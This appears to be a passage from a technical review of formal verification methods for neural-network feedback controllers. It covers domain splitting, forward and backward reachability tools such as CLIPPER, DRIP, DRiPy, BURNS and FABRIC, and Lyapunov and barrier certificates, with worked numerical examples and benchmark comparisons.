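The grid probably contributes much of this error. If the 128 position intervals cover at least 20 metres, each is at least about 16 centimetres wide, while the aircraft moves at most 5 centimetres in a hundredth of a second. The analysis rounds each result outwards to whole cells, so a tiny movement can count as a move to the next cell, and this can happen up to a hundred times per second.

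For continuous actuation, the controller changes its output at every instant, so the analysis can't step from one update to the next. The researchers replace the network with a linear model plus an error interval, valid over a region around each cell. They call the choice of this region a chicken-and-egg problem and solve it in four steps:

1. They simulate random trajectories from the cell for one time step, draw a region around their start and end points, and enlarge it by a chosen percentage.
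2. They fit a linear model to the network's output over the region and set the error interval from the largest differences.
3. CORA computes the states that this model can reach, including those at intermediate times.
4. If any intermediate set leaves the region, they enlarge the region and repeat the fitting and the computation.

The simulations only provide a candidate region, so an unlucky sample slows the analysis without making it unsound. The containment check in the fourth step justifies using the model for the whole time step, by the same reasoning as for a Picard enclosure.

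The check doesn't show that the error interval is large enough, so the researchers used two network verifiers, alpha-beta-CROWN and nnenum, to test whether the network's output always stays within it. The tools reached no answer for about 80 per cent of the cells, even with a time limit of 12 hours for alpha-beta-CROWN. Most of the remaining cells passed, but a few had counterexamples in which the output exceeded the interval by around 5 per cent. Widening all intervals by 10 per cent reduced the verified share only from 84 to 83 per cent.

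The 84 per cent figure therefore shows how much the method could verify if the error intervals are right, but it isn't a proof for the whole area it covers. The decline from 90 per cent to zero at fixed frequencies is better supported as a finding about the method, because a failure to verify doesn't depend on the error intervals being wide enough.

### Splitting the domain

If a set is too wide for useful bounds, the verifier can cut it into cells and follow each cell separately. In the sine example, one cut at zero stops the growth from ±2.1. Over [0, 2.1] the curve lies above its chord, so the lower line can be the chord and only the upper line needs the offset δ. The next state lies between −1.42 and 0.88. The other half gives the mirror image, so the combined set is ±1.42, which matches the true set. Another cut at zero reduces the next set to ±0.32, compared with ±3.06 without cuts.

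Each initial cell has its own chain of domains, so the cells can be analyzed on separate processors. Sidrane and colleagues found in preliminary trials that splitting the initial set tightened OVERT's results, but they left the effect of splitting on running time for later work. JuliaReach, a tool in the 2021 competition, also splits initial sets on some benchmarks.

Splitting only the initial set may be too early to help much. The resulting cells grow as the system moves, and a cell may not become too wide until several steps later, when the plant enters a region where its dynamics are strongly curved. CLIPPER, the tool from *Closing the Loop*, can therefore also split the set at an intermediate step.

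CLIPPER begins with a concrete pass over all the steps to get the domains over which it bounds the plant and the network. If the concrete sets don't prove the property, it carries linear bounds backwards through the steps to keep the dependence on earlier states. If this also fails, it can split the set at some step t* and must then prove the property for every cell.

The old bounds are still valid in each cell but no tighter, so each cell needs new ones. CLIPPER restarts the concrete computation from the cell, uses the resulting smaller sets as domains for all later steps, and rebuilds the bounds over them. These bounds hold only for trajectories that pass through that cell at step t*, so CLIPPER can't use them for the neighbouring cell.

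CLIPPER chooses where to split by estimating how strongly each state variable at each step affects the bound being tightened. It can also split on whether a neuron is active, but it never did so on the competition benchmarks because the estimated improvement from splitting the states was always larger. In the unicycle's 500-neuron network, only 7 neurons had an undecided sign during the first concrete pass. Most of the looseness that mattered came from the bounds on the plant.

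### CLIPPER's results

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on the 12 problem instances of ARCH-COMP 2025. It handled ten, certifying six of the eight whose specifications hold and computing reachable sets for the four whose specifications are false in the discretised version. It failed on a quadrotor with 12 state variables and on the spacecraft docking problem, and none of the other tools solved either of them.

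CORA handled eight instances, immrax seven, and OvertPoly, OVERTVerify and CROWN-Reach four each. CORA's final sets were the tightest on six instances and CLIPPER's on two. CORA was also faster than CLIPPER on both robot navigation problems and on the unicycle, where it took 13 seconds and CLIPPER took 79. According to the paper, this is probably because CLIPPER reports each set as a box, which suffers from the wrapping effect when a vehicle turns, while CORA uses shapes that can rotate with the vehicle. CLIPPER did better on problems with many state variables. It computed sets for the twelve-variable airplane in 15 seconds, while immrax took 61 and CORA gave no conclusive result.

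One of the six certificates can't refer to the system as printed. The appendix gives TORA a step length of 1 second and requires all four variables to stay within [−2, 2] for 20 steps. With that step length, the position after three steps is

x₁(3) = 2x₂(0) − 2x₁(0) + 2s₀ + s₁

where s₀ and s₁ are the sine terms, each at most 0.1 in size. The initial set has x₁ ≥ 0.6 and x₂ ≤ −0.6, so x₁(3) is at most −2.1 whatever the controller does. The experiment probably used steps of 0.1 seconds, as OVERT's version does, and then the certificate covers 2 seconds rather than 20.

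A separate experiment measured the benefit of splitting intermediate sets. Both versions of CLIPPER continued until they had 96 cells, but one could split only the initial set:

| Benchmark | Initial splits only: time, final volume | All splits: time, final volume |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 86 s, 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 108 s, 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control | 2,272 s, 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,619 s, 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |

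The final sets were 1.4 times smaller by volume for the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller for the attitude problem, and took 25 and 15 per cent longer to compute. Because the unicycle has four variables and the attitude problem has six, each side is only about 8 per cent shorter on average. That can be enough to complete a proof that narrowly fails, but not one whose sets are several times too wide.

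### The cost in many dimensions

Dividing the range of each of d variables into k pieces makes kᵈ cells. With at most 96 cells, a verifier can divide each of four variables into three pieces (81 cells), but each of six variables into only two (64 cells). Halving the range of each of the quadrotor's twelve variables would make 4,096 cells and, by the width-squared rule, reduce the gap in a one-variable bound to about a quarter of its size. Halving the ranges again would make nearly 17 million cells.

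Verification can take a lot of computation even with only two state variables if the network is large. Akinwande and colleagues also applied CLIPPER to a car that brakes automatically for an obstacle. The state consists of distance and speed, and the network processes images. Earlier work by Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the states into 10,000 cells and used 374 GPU-hours on this controller, but 3,868 cells remained undecided. CLIPPER decided 1,116 of these, leaving 2,752. The image experiments took 120 GPU-hours.

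OVERT's symbolic queries avoid this exponential growth in the number of problems because they need only two optimisation runs per state variable. The six-variable cruise-control problem took only 1.24 times as long as the larger two-variable pendulum problem, despite having more than twice as many steps. Each run can still become exponentially harder in the worst case, because more state variables allow more combinations of active neurons.

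Splitting takes less computation if only some variables need it. In the navigation problem, the robot's two position coordinates start in intervals of width 0.2, while its heading and speed start at exactly zero. The immrax tool therefore divides only the positions, into a 15 by 15 grid. This makes 225 cells, whereas dividing all four variables the same way would make 50,625.

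## Backward reachability: finding a domain when the start is unknown

A backward method begins with a target, usually an obstacle or another unsafe region, and searches for the states from which the system enters it. To rule out a state, the verifier needs bounds on the network that hold at that state. The relevant region is the set of states that lead to the target, which the search hasn't found yet.

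Running the network in reverse doesn't help. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) points out that a ReLU outputs 0 for every input of 0 or less, so one output can correspond to infinitely many inputs. A layer's weight matrix may also have no inverse. The two-neuron network from the control-range example outputs 1 whenever its two states add up to at least 1, so an output of 1 could come from any state in half of the plane.

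Backward analysis is still useful when trajectories divide. In one of Rober and colleagues' experiments, a robot starts in a square of side 1 centred at (−5, 0) and must pass a square obstacle at the origin. The controller steers some starting states above the obstacle and others below it. A forward tool that keeps one box per step has to cover both routes, so its boxes also cover the obstacle and the proof fails. The backward sets stay close to the obstacle, because the controller steers away from it, and they never touch the initial set. The backward analysis proved safety in 2.0 seconds, while the forward analysis took 0.5 seconds and did not prove it. Splitting the initial set in two would make the forward proof work only if the split followed the boundary the network had learned between the two routes.

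### Starting from the control limits

*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) avoids the circularity by ignoring the network at first. It assumes that every control input lies in a known set 𝒰, the control limits, and computes all states from which some input in 𝒰 leads to the target. It calls this the *backreachable set*. "Any-input set" is a clearer name, because "backreachable set" is easy to confuse with "backward reachable set", which refers to the states that enter the target under the network.

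The any-input set depends only on the plant and the limits. If the network's outputs lie in 𝒰, it contains every state from which the network steers into the target, so the verifier can safely bound the network over it. For one step back, the method works as follows:

1. If the plant is nonlinear, the verifier bounds it over a given region of states.
2. It finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable from which some input in 𝒰 leads to the target. These values form a box around the any-input set.
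3. It bounds the network over this box.
4. It repeats the minimisation and maximisation with the network's bounds in place of the free input. The result is an *outer set*, a box that contains the true backward reachable set.

To go back another step, the verifier uses the outer set as the new target. For linear plants, Rober and colleagues combine linear programs with CROWN's linear bounds. For nonlinear plants, their algorithm BReach-MILP uses OVERT's bounds on the plant and an exact mixed-integer encoding of the ReLU network.

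*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021), an earlier paper on these sets, notes that the any-input set is also useful by itself when the controller is a black box or has not been designed yet. A state outside the set is safe for one step under any controller that respects the limits.

### Who supplies the limits

The user supplies the state and control domains. Rober and colleagues assume that the control set 𝒰 is given, along with a region that contains all possible previous states. They consider this region particularly important in backward analysis because the target doesn't indicate which earlier states are realistic. A vehicle at a very high speed could enter an obstacle from far away, so without a speed limit the backward set may extend over a huge range of positions.

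Unless the model clips the network's output to 𝒰, someone has to prove that the network respects these limits. Rober and colleagues trained their robot's network to imitate velocity commands clipped to [−1, 1], but its last layer is a plain weighted sum, so its structure doesn't prevent an output of 1.05.

The one-variable system from the control-range examples, now with a target, shows how much depends on the limits:

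x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t),  u(t) = −0.5 · x(t),  target [−0.1, 0.1]

The closed loop halves the state, so the true backward reachable set for one step is [−0.2, 0.2]. With input limits of [−1, 1], the any-input set is [−1.1, 1.1]. Suppose that the verifier's bounds on the network over [−r, r] have an error of 0.1r:

−0.5x − 0.1r ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.1r

The verifier can rule out a state only if no input between these bounds leads to the target. It therefore keeps every state with 0.5|x| − 0.1r ≤ 0.1, which means |x| ≤ 0.2 + 0.2r. For r = 1.1, this gives ±0.42. Other limits give other results:

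| Input limits | Any-input set | Outer set |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 | ±10.1 | ±2.22 |
| ±1 | ±1.1 | ±0.42 |
| ±0.1 | ±0.2 | ±0.2 |
| ±0.05 | ±0.15 | ±0.15, which is too small |

Loose limits make the outer set larger than necessary, so the verifier may fail to prove that a safe starting state is safe. Limits that are too narrow produce a false proof. In the last row, the verifier reports x = 0.18 as safe, although the controller moves it to 0.09, inside the target. The program gives no warning, because it doesn't include the states that the limits leave out.

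Input limits that are valid near the target may also become too narrow further back. In the example, the true set doubles with each step back, and after five steps it is [−3.2, 3.2]. At x = 3.2 the controller outputs −1.6. If the hardware and the model both clip the input at ±1, that state doesn't reach the target in five steps, so excluding it is correct. If neither clips the input, limits of ±1 are too narrow at this step, even though they were valid for the first.

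Loose limits on the control input also loosen the bounds on the plant if the input appears inside a nonlinear term, as with the tilting thruster. Rober and colleagues' second robot has its speed v and heading θ as control inputs, and its position changes by v cos θ and v sin θ. After BReach-MILP computes the any-input set, it bounds the plant again over this smaller set of states. But it still uses the full limits for v and θ, so the second pass doesn't reduce the looseness that comes from the inputs.

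The same robot shows that the numbers used to represent a control input can create a danger. Its network outputs a heading between 0 and 2π, and both endpoints mean "straight to the right". Just above the horizontal axis the network should output a heading near 0, and just below it a heading near 2π. A ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere in between it outputs π and drives the robot to the left. If the robot is to the right of the obstacle, it drives into the obstacle.

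Rober and colleagues found this flaw because the backward sets extended to the right, away from the initial set. They note that if headings had been between −π and π, the flaw would have appeared on the left, where the robot starts, and the system would have been unsafe.

### Cutting the any-input set into cells

The any-input set may be so large that linear bounds on the network are almost useless over it. Rober and colleagues therefore cut it into cells and bound the network over each. Their *guided* method simulates random states from the set and draws a box around those that reach the target. The outer set will contain this box anyway, so cutting inside it gains nothing. The method then cuts the remaining cells, starting with those furthest from the box.

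The test used a linear model of a quadrotor with six state variables. The coarsest uniform division that proved safety cut each variable's range into five equal parts, which made 15,625 cells and took 1,365 seconds. The guided method used up to 750 cells and took 28 seconds.

The quadrotor result also has no time limit. The first outer set lay inside the obstacle's set of states, so any state that could enter the obstacle in one step was already in the obstacle set. No trajectory that starts outside can therefore enter it, and the verifier doesn't need to compute any further steps back. This argument still assumes that the control limits and the region of states are correct.

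Using smaller cells can't remove the error that comes from describing each set as a box. On a double integrator, Rober and colleagues compared their outer boxes with the tightest boxes around simulated backward sets. At the last step, the original method's box had 25.5 times the area of the tightest box. Their improved algorithm, HyBReach-LP, reduced this to 5.7 times. Some error remained even with a grid of 100 by 100 cells, because a calculated trajectory can pass through corners of the boxes that lie outside the true sets.

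### DRIP: using each result as the next domain

After one pass, the verifier has an outer set that is usually smaller than the any-input set. Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei (2022), in *DRIP*, use this set as the domain for a second pass, and repeat. In the example with input limits of ±1, the half-widths are:

| Round | Domain | Error of the network bounds | New outer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.1 | 0.11 | ±0.42 |
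| 2 | ±0.42 | 0.042 | ±0.284 |
| 3 | ±0.284 | 0.028 | ±0.257 |
| Limit | ±0.25 | 0.025 | ±0.25 |

Each of these sets is sound. The first domain contains the true set, ±0.2, so the network bounds hold at every state in the true set. Those states all satisfy the constraints, so the next domain also contains the true set. The new bounds may be false outside the new domain, but earlier rounds have already ruled out those states. The verifier can therefore stop after any round and use the result.

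The refinement stops at ±0.25 because the bounds still have some error there. From x = 0.25, the controller moves the system to 0.125, which is outside the target. But the bounds have an error of 0.025, so the verifier can't rule out a next state of 0.1, at the edge of the target. It has to keep x = 0.25 in the domain, so the domain doesn't shrink and the bounds don't tighten.

With looser bounds, refinement may not shrink the outer set at all. If the error were 0.45r, the first pass from ±1.1 would give 0.2 + 0.99 = 1.19, which is larger than the domain, so the outer set would stay at ±1.1 however often the loop ran. Splitting the domain can help in such cases, and it also lowers the limit when refinement does work. If the error is always a tenth of an interval's half-width, splitting the original example's domain at zero and refining each half lowers the limit from ±0.25 to about ±0.222.

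Refinement makes loose control limits much less harmful. With initial limits of ±10, the outer set shrinks from ±2.22 to ±0.644, ±0.329 and then ±0.266, so starting with looser limits adds about two rounds. Refinement can't correct limits that are too narrow. If the first domain is ±0.15, no later round restores the states between 0.15 and 0.2.

The remaining looseness also compounds over several steps. At the limit, the outer set is 1.25 times as wide as the true set. If the verifier uses this outer set as the target for the next step back and refines again, it gets ±0.625, which is 1.25², or about 1.56, times as wide as the true set of ±0.4.

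### DRIP's measurements

Everett and colleagues also replaced the boxes with *polytopes*, sets with flat faces that can point in any direction. For each face of the target, DRIP uses CROWN to bound the closed loop, and the bound gives a new face of the outer set. In the one-variable example, the face x(t+1) ≤ 0.1 yields the constraint 0.5x − 0.1r ≤ 0.1. In two or more dimensions, the new faces usually fit the true set better than the sides of a box do. DRIP can also bound the network over the polytope without first enlarging it to a box.

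In a test on a double integrator whose controller has two hidden layers of five neurons, DRIP's final error was 371 times smaller than that of the original control-limits method, and both took about 0.3 seconds. Error here means the outer set's excess area as a fraction of the true area, so the set itself did not become 371 times smaller.

Refining the domain accounts for only part of this gain. With boxes, five rounds of refinement improved the bounds substantially, but further rounds didn't help. With polytopes as outer sets, five rounds gave nearly perfect bounds for the first three steps back. Bounding the network over polytopes as well made the bounds for the last two steps much tighter.

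In a second test, DRIP proved that the linear robot never enters its obstacle from outside, whatever its starting position. Everett and colleagues divided the obstacle into four cells, a quarter as many as in earlier work, and refined the one-step set 15 times. The refined set lay entirely inside the obstacle, which proves safety for all later steps, as with the quadrotor.

Polytopes can gain many faces over several steps, because each round adds as many faces as the target has and the outer set then becomes the target for the next step. With two state variables and five rounds per step, the number of faces can reach 24 after one step back, 124 after two and more than 15,000 after five. Everett and colleagues suggest replacing the polytope with a simpler set if this becomes a problem, but they didn't need to in their experiments.

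The FABRIC paper credits DRIP with eliminating the need to know control bounds in advance, but DRIP's published algorithm still computes its first domain from 𝒰. The refinement step works from any domain that contains the true set, so a user without control limits could start from another such domain.

### DRiPy: starting from the operating domain

DRIP assumes that the plant is linear. In the FABRIC paper, Akinwande and colleagues extend it to nonlinear plants with an algorithm called DRiPy, which starts from the operating domain D and needs no control limits. In each round, DRiPy does the following:

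1. It encodes the ReLU network and OvertPoly's bounds on the plant over the current domain.
2. It minimises and maximises each state variable, subject to the next state lying in the target.
3. It uses the resulting box as the new domain.

The loop ends when a round shrinks the volume by less than about 1 per cent, or after ten rounds. In the one-variable example, starting from D = [−6, 6] would give ±1.4, ±0.48, ±0.296 and ±0.259 in successive rounds. If the network is encoded exactly, the error that shrinks from round to round comes mainly from the bounds on the plant.

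DRiPy replaces an assumption about the inputs with the assumption, discussed earlier, that D contains all the relevant states. When the algorithm analyses several steps together, every intermediate state must also lie in D, so the result omits any trajectory that leaves D before entering the target.

Akinwande and colleagues compared DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP, a version of the control-limits method for nonlinear plants. Both computed five steps back from each benchmark's avoid set. These are the results for the smallest of three networks per benchmark:

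| Benchmark | HyBReach-MILP: time, volume | DRiPy without refinement | DRiPy with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 1.1 s, 0.144 | 1.6 s, 0.167 | 5.2 s, 0.042 |
| Unicycle | 5,501 s, 1,840 | 61 s, 151 | 1,898 s, 40 |
| Attitude control | 1,872 s, 373,000 | 78 s, 25,700 | 1,166 s, 125 |

Refinement reduced the volume about fourfold on TORA and the unicycle and about 200-fold on attitude control. The difference is smaller per variable. The attitude problem has six variables, so a 200-fold reduction in volume makes each side about 2.4 times shorter on average, compared with about 1.4 times on TORA and the unicycle.

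Even so, the attitude result is a large practical improvement. The operating domain has a volume of about 593,000. HyBReach-MILP's outer set has a volume equal to 63 per cent of that, so it could exclude few starting states. The figure for DRiPy's set is 4.3 per cent before refinement and 0.02 per cent afterwards.

The extra rounds made the attitude computation 15 times longer and the unicycle computation 31 times longer. The added time depends on how quickly the loop converges. With the medium-sized unicycle network, refinement needed far fewer rounds and took only 125 seconds in total, and the resulting set was almost the same size.

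Comparing DRiPy with and without refinement is more informative about the effect of the starting domain than comparing it with HyBReach-MILP, because only the refinement differs. Other differences affect the HyBReach-MILP comparison. HyBReach-MILP needs control limits, which Akinwande and colleagues chose by a parameter search, so its results depend on how good that search was. It also often ran out of time, so they had to use the solver's unfinished, looser bounds. On attitude control, they gave it a coarser OVERT setting than DRiPy because it timed out otherwise.

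A user who doesn't know the control limits could also compute them from the network over D, using the range methods described earlier. The method would then rely on the operating domain, as DRiPy does.

### Proving that the system reaches a goal

An outer set can't prove that a system reaches a goal. Suppose the target in the example, [−0.1, 0.1], is a goal instead of an obstacle. The refined outer set, [−0.25, 0.25], contains the state 0.23, which the controller moves to 0.115, outside the goal. To prove that every starting state reaches the goal, the verifier needs an *underapproximation*, or *inner set*, which contains only states that reach it.

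Disturbances make the outer and inner sets approximate different groups of states. Akinwande and colleagues distinguish states that may enter the target under some disturbance from states that must enter it under every disturbance. An outer set has to contain all states that may enter an obstacle, while an inner set can contain only states that must enter a goal.

*BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) computes inner sets for nonlinear plants. Its algorithm takes a state that reaches the goal and looks for the nearest state that might miss it. All states closer than that reach the goal, so they form a ball that belongs to the inner set. The algorithm repeats this for many starting points and takes the union of the balls. If the union contains the whole initial set, the system is guaranteed to reach the goal.

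Sidrane and Tumova overapproximate the plant with OVERT and still get an underapproximation, because looser bounds on the plant only add possible ways to miss the goal. Those bounds can bring the nearest apparent failure closer and shrink the ball, but they can't make it too large.

A domain that is too wide can therefore leave the inner set empty. In the one-variable example, suppose the error of 0.1r comes from the plant's bounds. Over [−1.1, 1.1], the error is 0.11. Even from x = 0, the verifier can't exclude a next state of 0.11, which is outside the goal, so the ball around zero is empty. Over [−0.25, 0.25], the error is 0.025, and the ball extends to ±0.15.

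A domain that is too narrow is dangerous here too, because the solver looks for failures only where its bounds are valid. If the domain is [−0.15, 0.3] and the ball's centre is −0.1, the nearest failure it can find is at 0.2, which is 0.3 from the centre. The ball would then extend down to −0.4 and include states below −0.2, all of which miss the goal. An implementation has to discard the part of the ball outside the domain and, over several steps, also ensure that no trajectory from the ball leaves the domain.

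### How the domain affects sampling

BURNS must centre each ball on a state that reaches the goal. It finds such states by *rejection sampling*, which means drawing random states from the domain, simulating them and keeping those that end in the goal. In the example, 18 per cent of the states in [−1.1, 1.1] reach the goal in one step. If a state had six independent variables, each with the same chance of reaching its goal range, only about one sample in 28,000 would succeed.

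Akinwande and colleagues encountered this problem when they reimplemented BURNS for their benchmarks. On attitude control, they drew up to 50 million samples, the most their memory allowed, and still had difficulty finding suitable states with BURNS. Their own best inner set for attitude control has a volume of about 0.0007, while the operating domain has a volume of about 593,000. If the true set were that small, 50 million uniform samples would contain on average only 0.06 states from it.

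Their own methods instead sample from an outer set, which makes successful samples more frequent without excluding any state that can reach the goal. An outer set with a volume of 125, as DRiPy found for the avoid set, would make successful samples about 4,700 times as frequent.

Akinwande and colleagues propose three ways to turn the outer set into an inner one:

- SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre.
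- CRISP simulates sample states and looks for the largest box within the region spanned by the successful ones.
- CLEAN looks for the largest box that contains no unsuccessful samples.

Sampling doesn't verify the states between samples, so a forward analysis then checks that every state in the candidate box ends up in the goal. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes the same principle in a search for the largest part of the outer set whose computed forward image stays in the target.

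This check uses the candidate as its domain, which makes the bounds tighter. In the one-variable example, a candidate ±q passes if 0.5q + 0.1q ≤ 0.1, so q can be as large as 0.167. The true set of ±0.2 lies between an inner set of ±0.167 and an outer set of ±0.25. If the outer set is missing some states, the inner set may be smaller than necessary, but it is still valid if the forward check is sound.

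These are the results for five steps back with the smallest networks:

| Benchmark | BURNS: time, volume | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 33 s, 0.00064 | 7 s, 0.00002 | 9 s, 0.00038 | 7 s, 0.000002 |
| Unicycle | 606 s, none | 158 s, 0.006 | 137 s, 0.019 | 50 s, 0.017 |
| Attitude control | 558 s, none | 18,041 s, 0.0001 | 5,297 s, 0.0007 | 13,828 s, 0.0004 |

BURNS found the largest set on TORA, where sampling is easy, but found no set with any volume on the other two benchmarks. CRISP was the most reliable of the new methods, but its sets are still small. In the attitude problem, the goal region has a volume of 1, about 1,500 times that of the inner set. A proof succeeds only if the system's computed states fit inside the inner set, which is hard when that set is so small.

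*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes inner and outer sets together, for networks with polynomial activation functions. The user must also supply a box of inputs. The method repeatedly splits this box, discarding parts that certainly miss the target and keeping parts that certainly reach it. The paper defines the backward reachable set as a subset of the given box, so the guarantee doesn't cover states outside it. In the largest control experiment, the certified sets apply to a linearised model of a running robot, which is checked against the simulator only by testing.

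### Combining backward and forward analysis

FABRIC uses backward analysis only for the last few steps before the target and forward analysis for the rest. Proving that the system reaches a goal requires the last forward set to lie inside the backward inner set. Proving that it avoids an obstacle requires that no forward set touch the obstacle and that the last one not touch any of the backward outer sets.

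Akinwande and colleagues used five backward steps out of 20 for TORA, three out of 50 for the unicycle and two out of ten for attitude control. With the largest networks, the running times were:

| Benchmark | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3.3 s | 16.7 s | 8.9 s |
| Unicycle | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
| Attitude control | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s |

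A single forward run can check both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. When checking both, FABRIC was 3.7 times faster on the unicycle but took about twice as long on attitude control and nearly eight times as long on TORA. FABRIC saves time when the last forward steps are slow to compute and the backward sets are easy to compute.

The forward analysis could also help choose the backward domain, since only states that the system can reach matter for the proof. Akinwande and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wang, Chen and others that refines domains by combining the two directions, but so far only for linear plants. DRiPy begins with the full operating domain, even though FABRIC has already computed a box for the step where the backward analysis ends.

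## Stability and safety certificates: proofs confined to a region

Forward and backward analyses usually follow the system for a fixed number of steps. A *certificate* is a function of the state whose value changes in a known way along every trajectory. It lets a verifier prove a property for unlimited time by checking a condition on a single step, or on a rate of change, at every state in a chosen region.

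### Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and invariant sets

An *invariant set* is a set of states that no trajectory leaves. Both kinds of certificate below work by establishing one.

A *Lyapunov function* V proves that the system settles at an equilibrium, such as the pendulum at rest in the upright position. V is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. For discrete-time systems, the alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues states the condition as

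V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x(t))

where κ is a positive constant. In continuous time, the rate of change of V has to be negative. The states from which the system converges to the equilibrium form its *region of attraction*, and the certificate proves that some set of states lies inside this region.

A *barrier function* h proves safety without requiring convergence. It is zero or positive on the set that the system must not leave and negative outside it. At every state in that set, the rate of change of h must be at least −α · h, where α is a positive constant. So h may fall while it is positive, but the maximum rate at which it may fall shrinks as h approaches zero, and at zero it can't fall.

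The region over which the verifier checks either condition is often called the *region of interest*. It serves as both the operating domain D and the approximation domain. It is usually a box, because alpha-beta-CROWN accepts only boxes as input.

### Why checking a box doesn't certify the box

Take V = x₁² + x₂² and D = [−1, 1] × [−0.5, 0.5]. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees about the origin and moves it 10 per cent closer. V then falls by 19 per cent per step, so the condition holds throughout D. But the state (0.9, 0) moves to about (0.57, 0.57), which is outside D. The verifier did not check states outside D, so if the plant behaves differently there, the system may never return to D.

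The check does certify a *level set*, meaning all states where V is below some threshold ρ, if the whole set fits inside D. The largest such set here is the disc of radius 0.5, where V is below 0.25. From any state in the disc, the next value of V is lower, so the next state is also in the disc. The disc has an area of 0.79 and the box an area of 2, so the certified set covers 39 per cent of the box.

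A flatter level set would fit the box better, but V must also decrease as the system moves. With V = x₁² + 4x₂², the largest level set inside D is an ellipse that covers 79 per cent of D. However, when the example system moves from (1, 0) to (0.64, 0.64), this V rises from 1 to about 2.

The loss grows with dimension. The largest ball that fits inside a cube takes up 8 per cent of the cube's volume when there are six state variables and 0.03 per cent when there are twelve.

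### Keeping the next state in the region

A discrete-time system can jump across the boundary of a level set in one step. This matters when V is a neural network, because V may be low outside the region the verifier checked. Suppose V equals x² on D = [−1, 1] but dips to 0.3 at x = 3. A step from 0.9 to 3 lowers V from 0.81 to 0.3 but leaves D. The quadratic V in the previous example has no such dips, so its disc needs no further check.

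Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, add the missing check. They define the certified set S as all states in D where V is below ρ. For every state x in D, the verifier then has to prove that at least one of these statements is true:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is not in S.
- V falls by the required fraction, and the next state is in D.

Together these make S invariant, because the next state has a lower V and is still in D. The first alternative also means the verifier doesn't have to prove anything about states that the certificate doesn't cover. According to Yang and colleagues, earlier methods imposed the decrease condition on all of D and then took the largest level set inside D, which was smaller than necessary and not guaranteed to be invariant.

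In the new formulation, S may extend to the edges of D. In the turning example, every state within 0.556 of the origin moves to within 0.5 of it and therefore stays in D. The threshold ρ can rise from 0.25 to 0.309, and S then covers 47 per cent of the box. In an example from Yang and colleagues, each step moves the state straight towards the origin, 10 per cent closer than before. The next state is always in D, so the certificate covers the whole square box, compared with 79 per cent under the older method.

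The new formulation found larger certified sets than the other when both were applied to the same trained networks for a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, so better training cannot explain the gain.

In continuous time, a trajectory can't jump out of the box D, but it can leave through a side that cuts off a level set of V. The tutorial therefore also requires that the state not be moving outwards wherever V is below the threshold on the sides of D.

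### The size of the region

A small D limits the result, since S can never be larger than D. A larger D contains more states to check, and the decrease condition may be false at some of them. Yang and colleagues encountered this with a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, which has six state variables. When they imposed the condition on all of D, a gradient-based search found violations throughout training. The condition could hold only if all of D lay inside the region of attraction. With their own formulation, they verified a controller for the same region in 1.1 hours.

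The size of D still matters in that formulation. The verifier splits D into cells and has to examine each one, although it can dismiss a cell as soon as its lower bound on V reaches ρ. Yang and colleagues note that a small D with a relatively large S is easier to verify than a large D with a relatively small S.

The right size for D also depends on the actuator limits. For a pendulum whose controller can measure only the angle, they extended D to 0.4π in both angle and angular velocity when the motor could supply a third of gravity's maximum torque. With a motor about four times as strong, they extended it to 0.7π for a quadratic V and π for a neural one.

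Published comparisons of certified sets partly reflect the choice of region. For the standard pendulum, Yang and colleagues compare their result with three earlier methods, using the region reported for each. Their own region is a square from −12 to 12 in both variables, with an area of 576. Two of the earlier methods used discs of radius 6 and 4, so they could have certified at most 20 and 9 per cent of that area, respectively, however good their controllers were.

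Disturbances set a minimum size for the certified set. In the tutorial's version, a disturbance may add up to ν to V at each step, and the level set is invariant only if ρ ≥ ν/κ. With κ = 0.1 and ν = 0.02, ρ must be at least 0.2, which the disc in the first example satisfies. With ν = 0.03, ρ would have to be at least 0.3, but the largest disc that fits in the box has ρ = 0.25, so the user would need a larger box or a controller that reduces V faster.

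Many certificates also leave out a small region around the equilibrium, where V is so close to zero that the verifier's bounds can't show that it falls. Yang and colleagues found a coding error in how earlier work on a six-variable aircraft model excluded this region. The code was meant to exclude a state only if all six variables were below 0.1 in magnitude, which would remove a millionth of the box. Instead, it excluded a state if any one variable was below 0.1, which removed 47 per cent of the box. After the earlier method's developers corrected the region, Yang and colleagues could not train a controller successfully with the new code.

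### Actuator limits in a barrier certificate

A *control barrier function* shows that a safe control input exists at every state, but does not specify which one the controller picks. The tutorial's condition uses the best input within the actuator limits. The input enters the tutorial's plant model linearly, so the verifier only needs to test the corners of the set of permitted inputs.

Suppose a plant's state x changes at the rate x + u, and let h = 1 − x², so that the safe set is [−1, 1]. At x = 1, the controller needs an input u of −1 or lower to stop x from growing. The certificate is therefore valid with actuator limits of ±1 but not with limits of ±0.9, for which the safe set has to shrink to [−0.9, 0.9].

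Unlike in reachability analysis, overstating the actuator limits can produce a false proof of stability or safety, because the proof may rely on inputs that the actuator cannot supply. A valid control barrier function also does not prove that a particular network is safe, since the network may produce an unsafe input even where a safe one exists. Verifying the network requires checking the barrier condition with the network's own output as the control input.

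### Enlarging the region during training

If D is fixed, the user must guess before training how large a region the controller will be able to stabilise. Yang and colleagues begin training with a small box and enlarge it until it covers their region of interest, so they still choose its final extent. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated trajectories to determine the final box.

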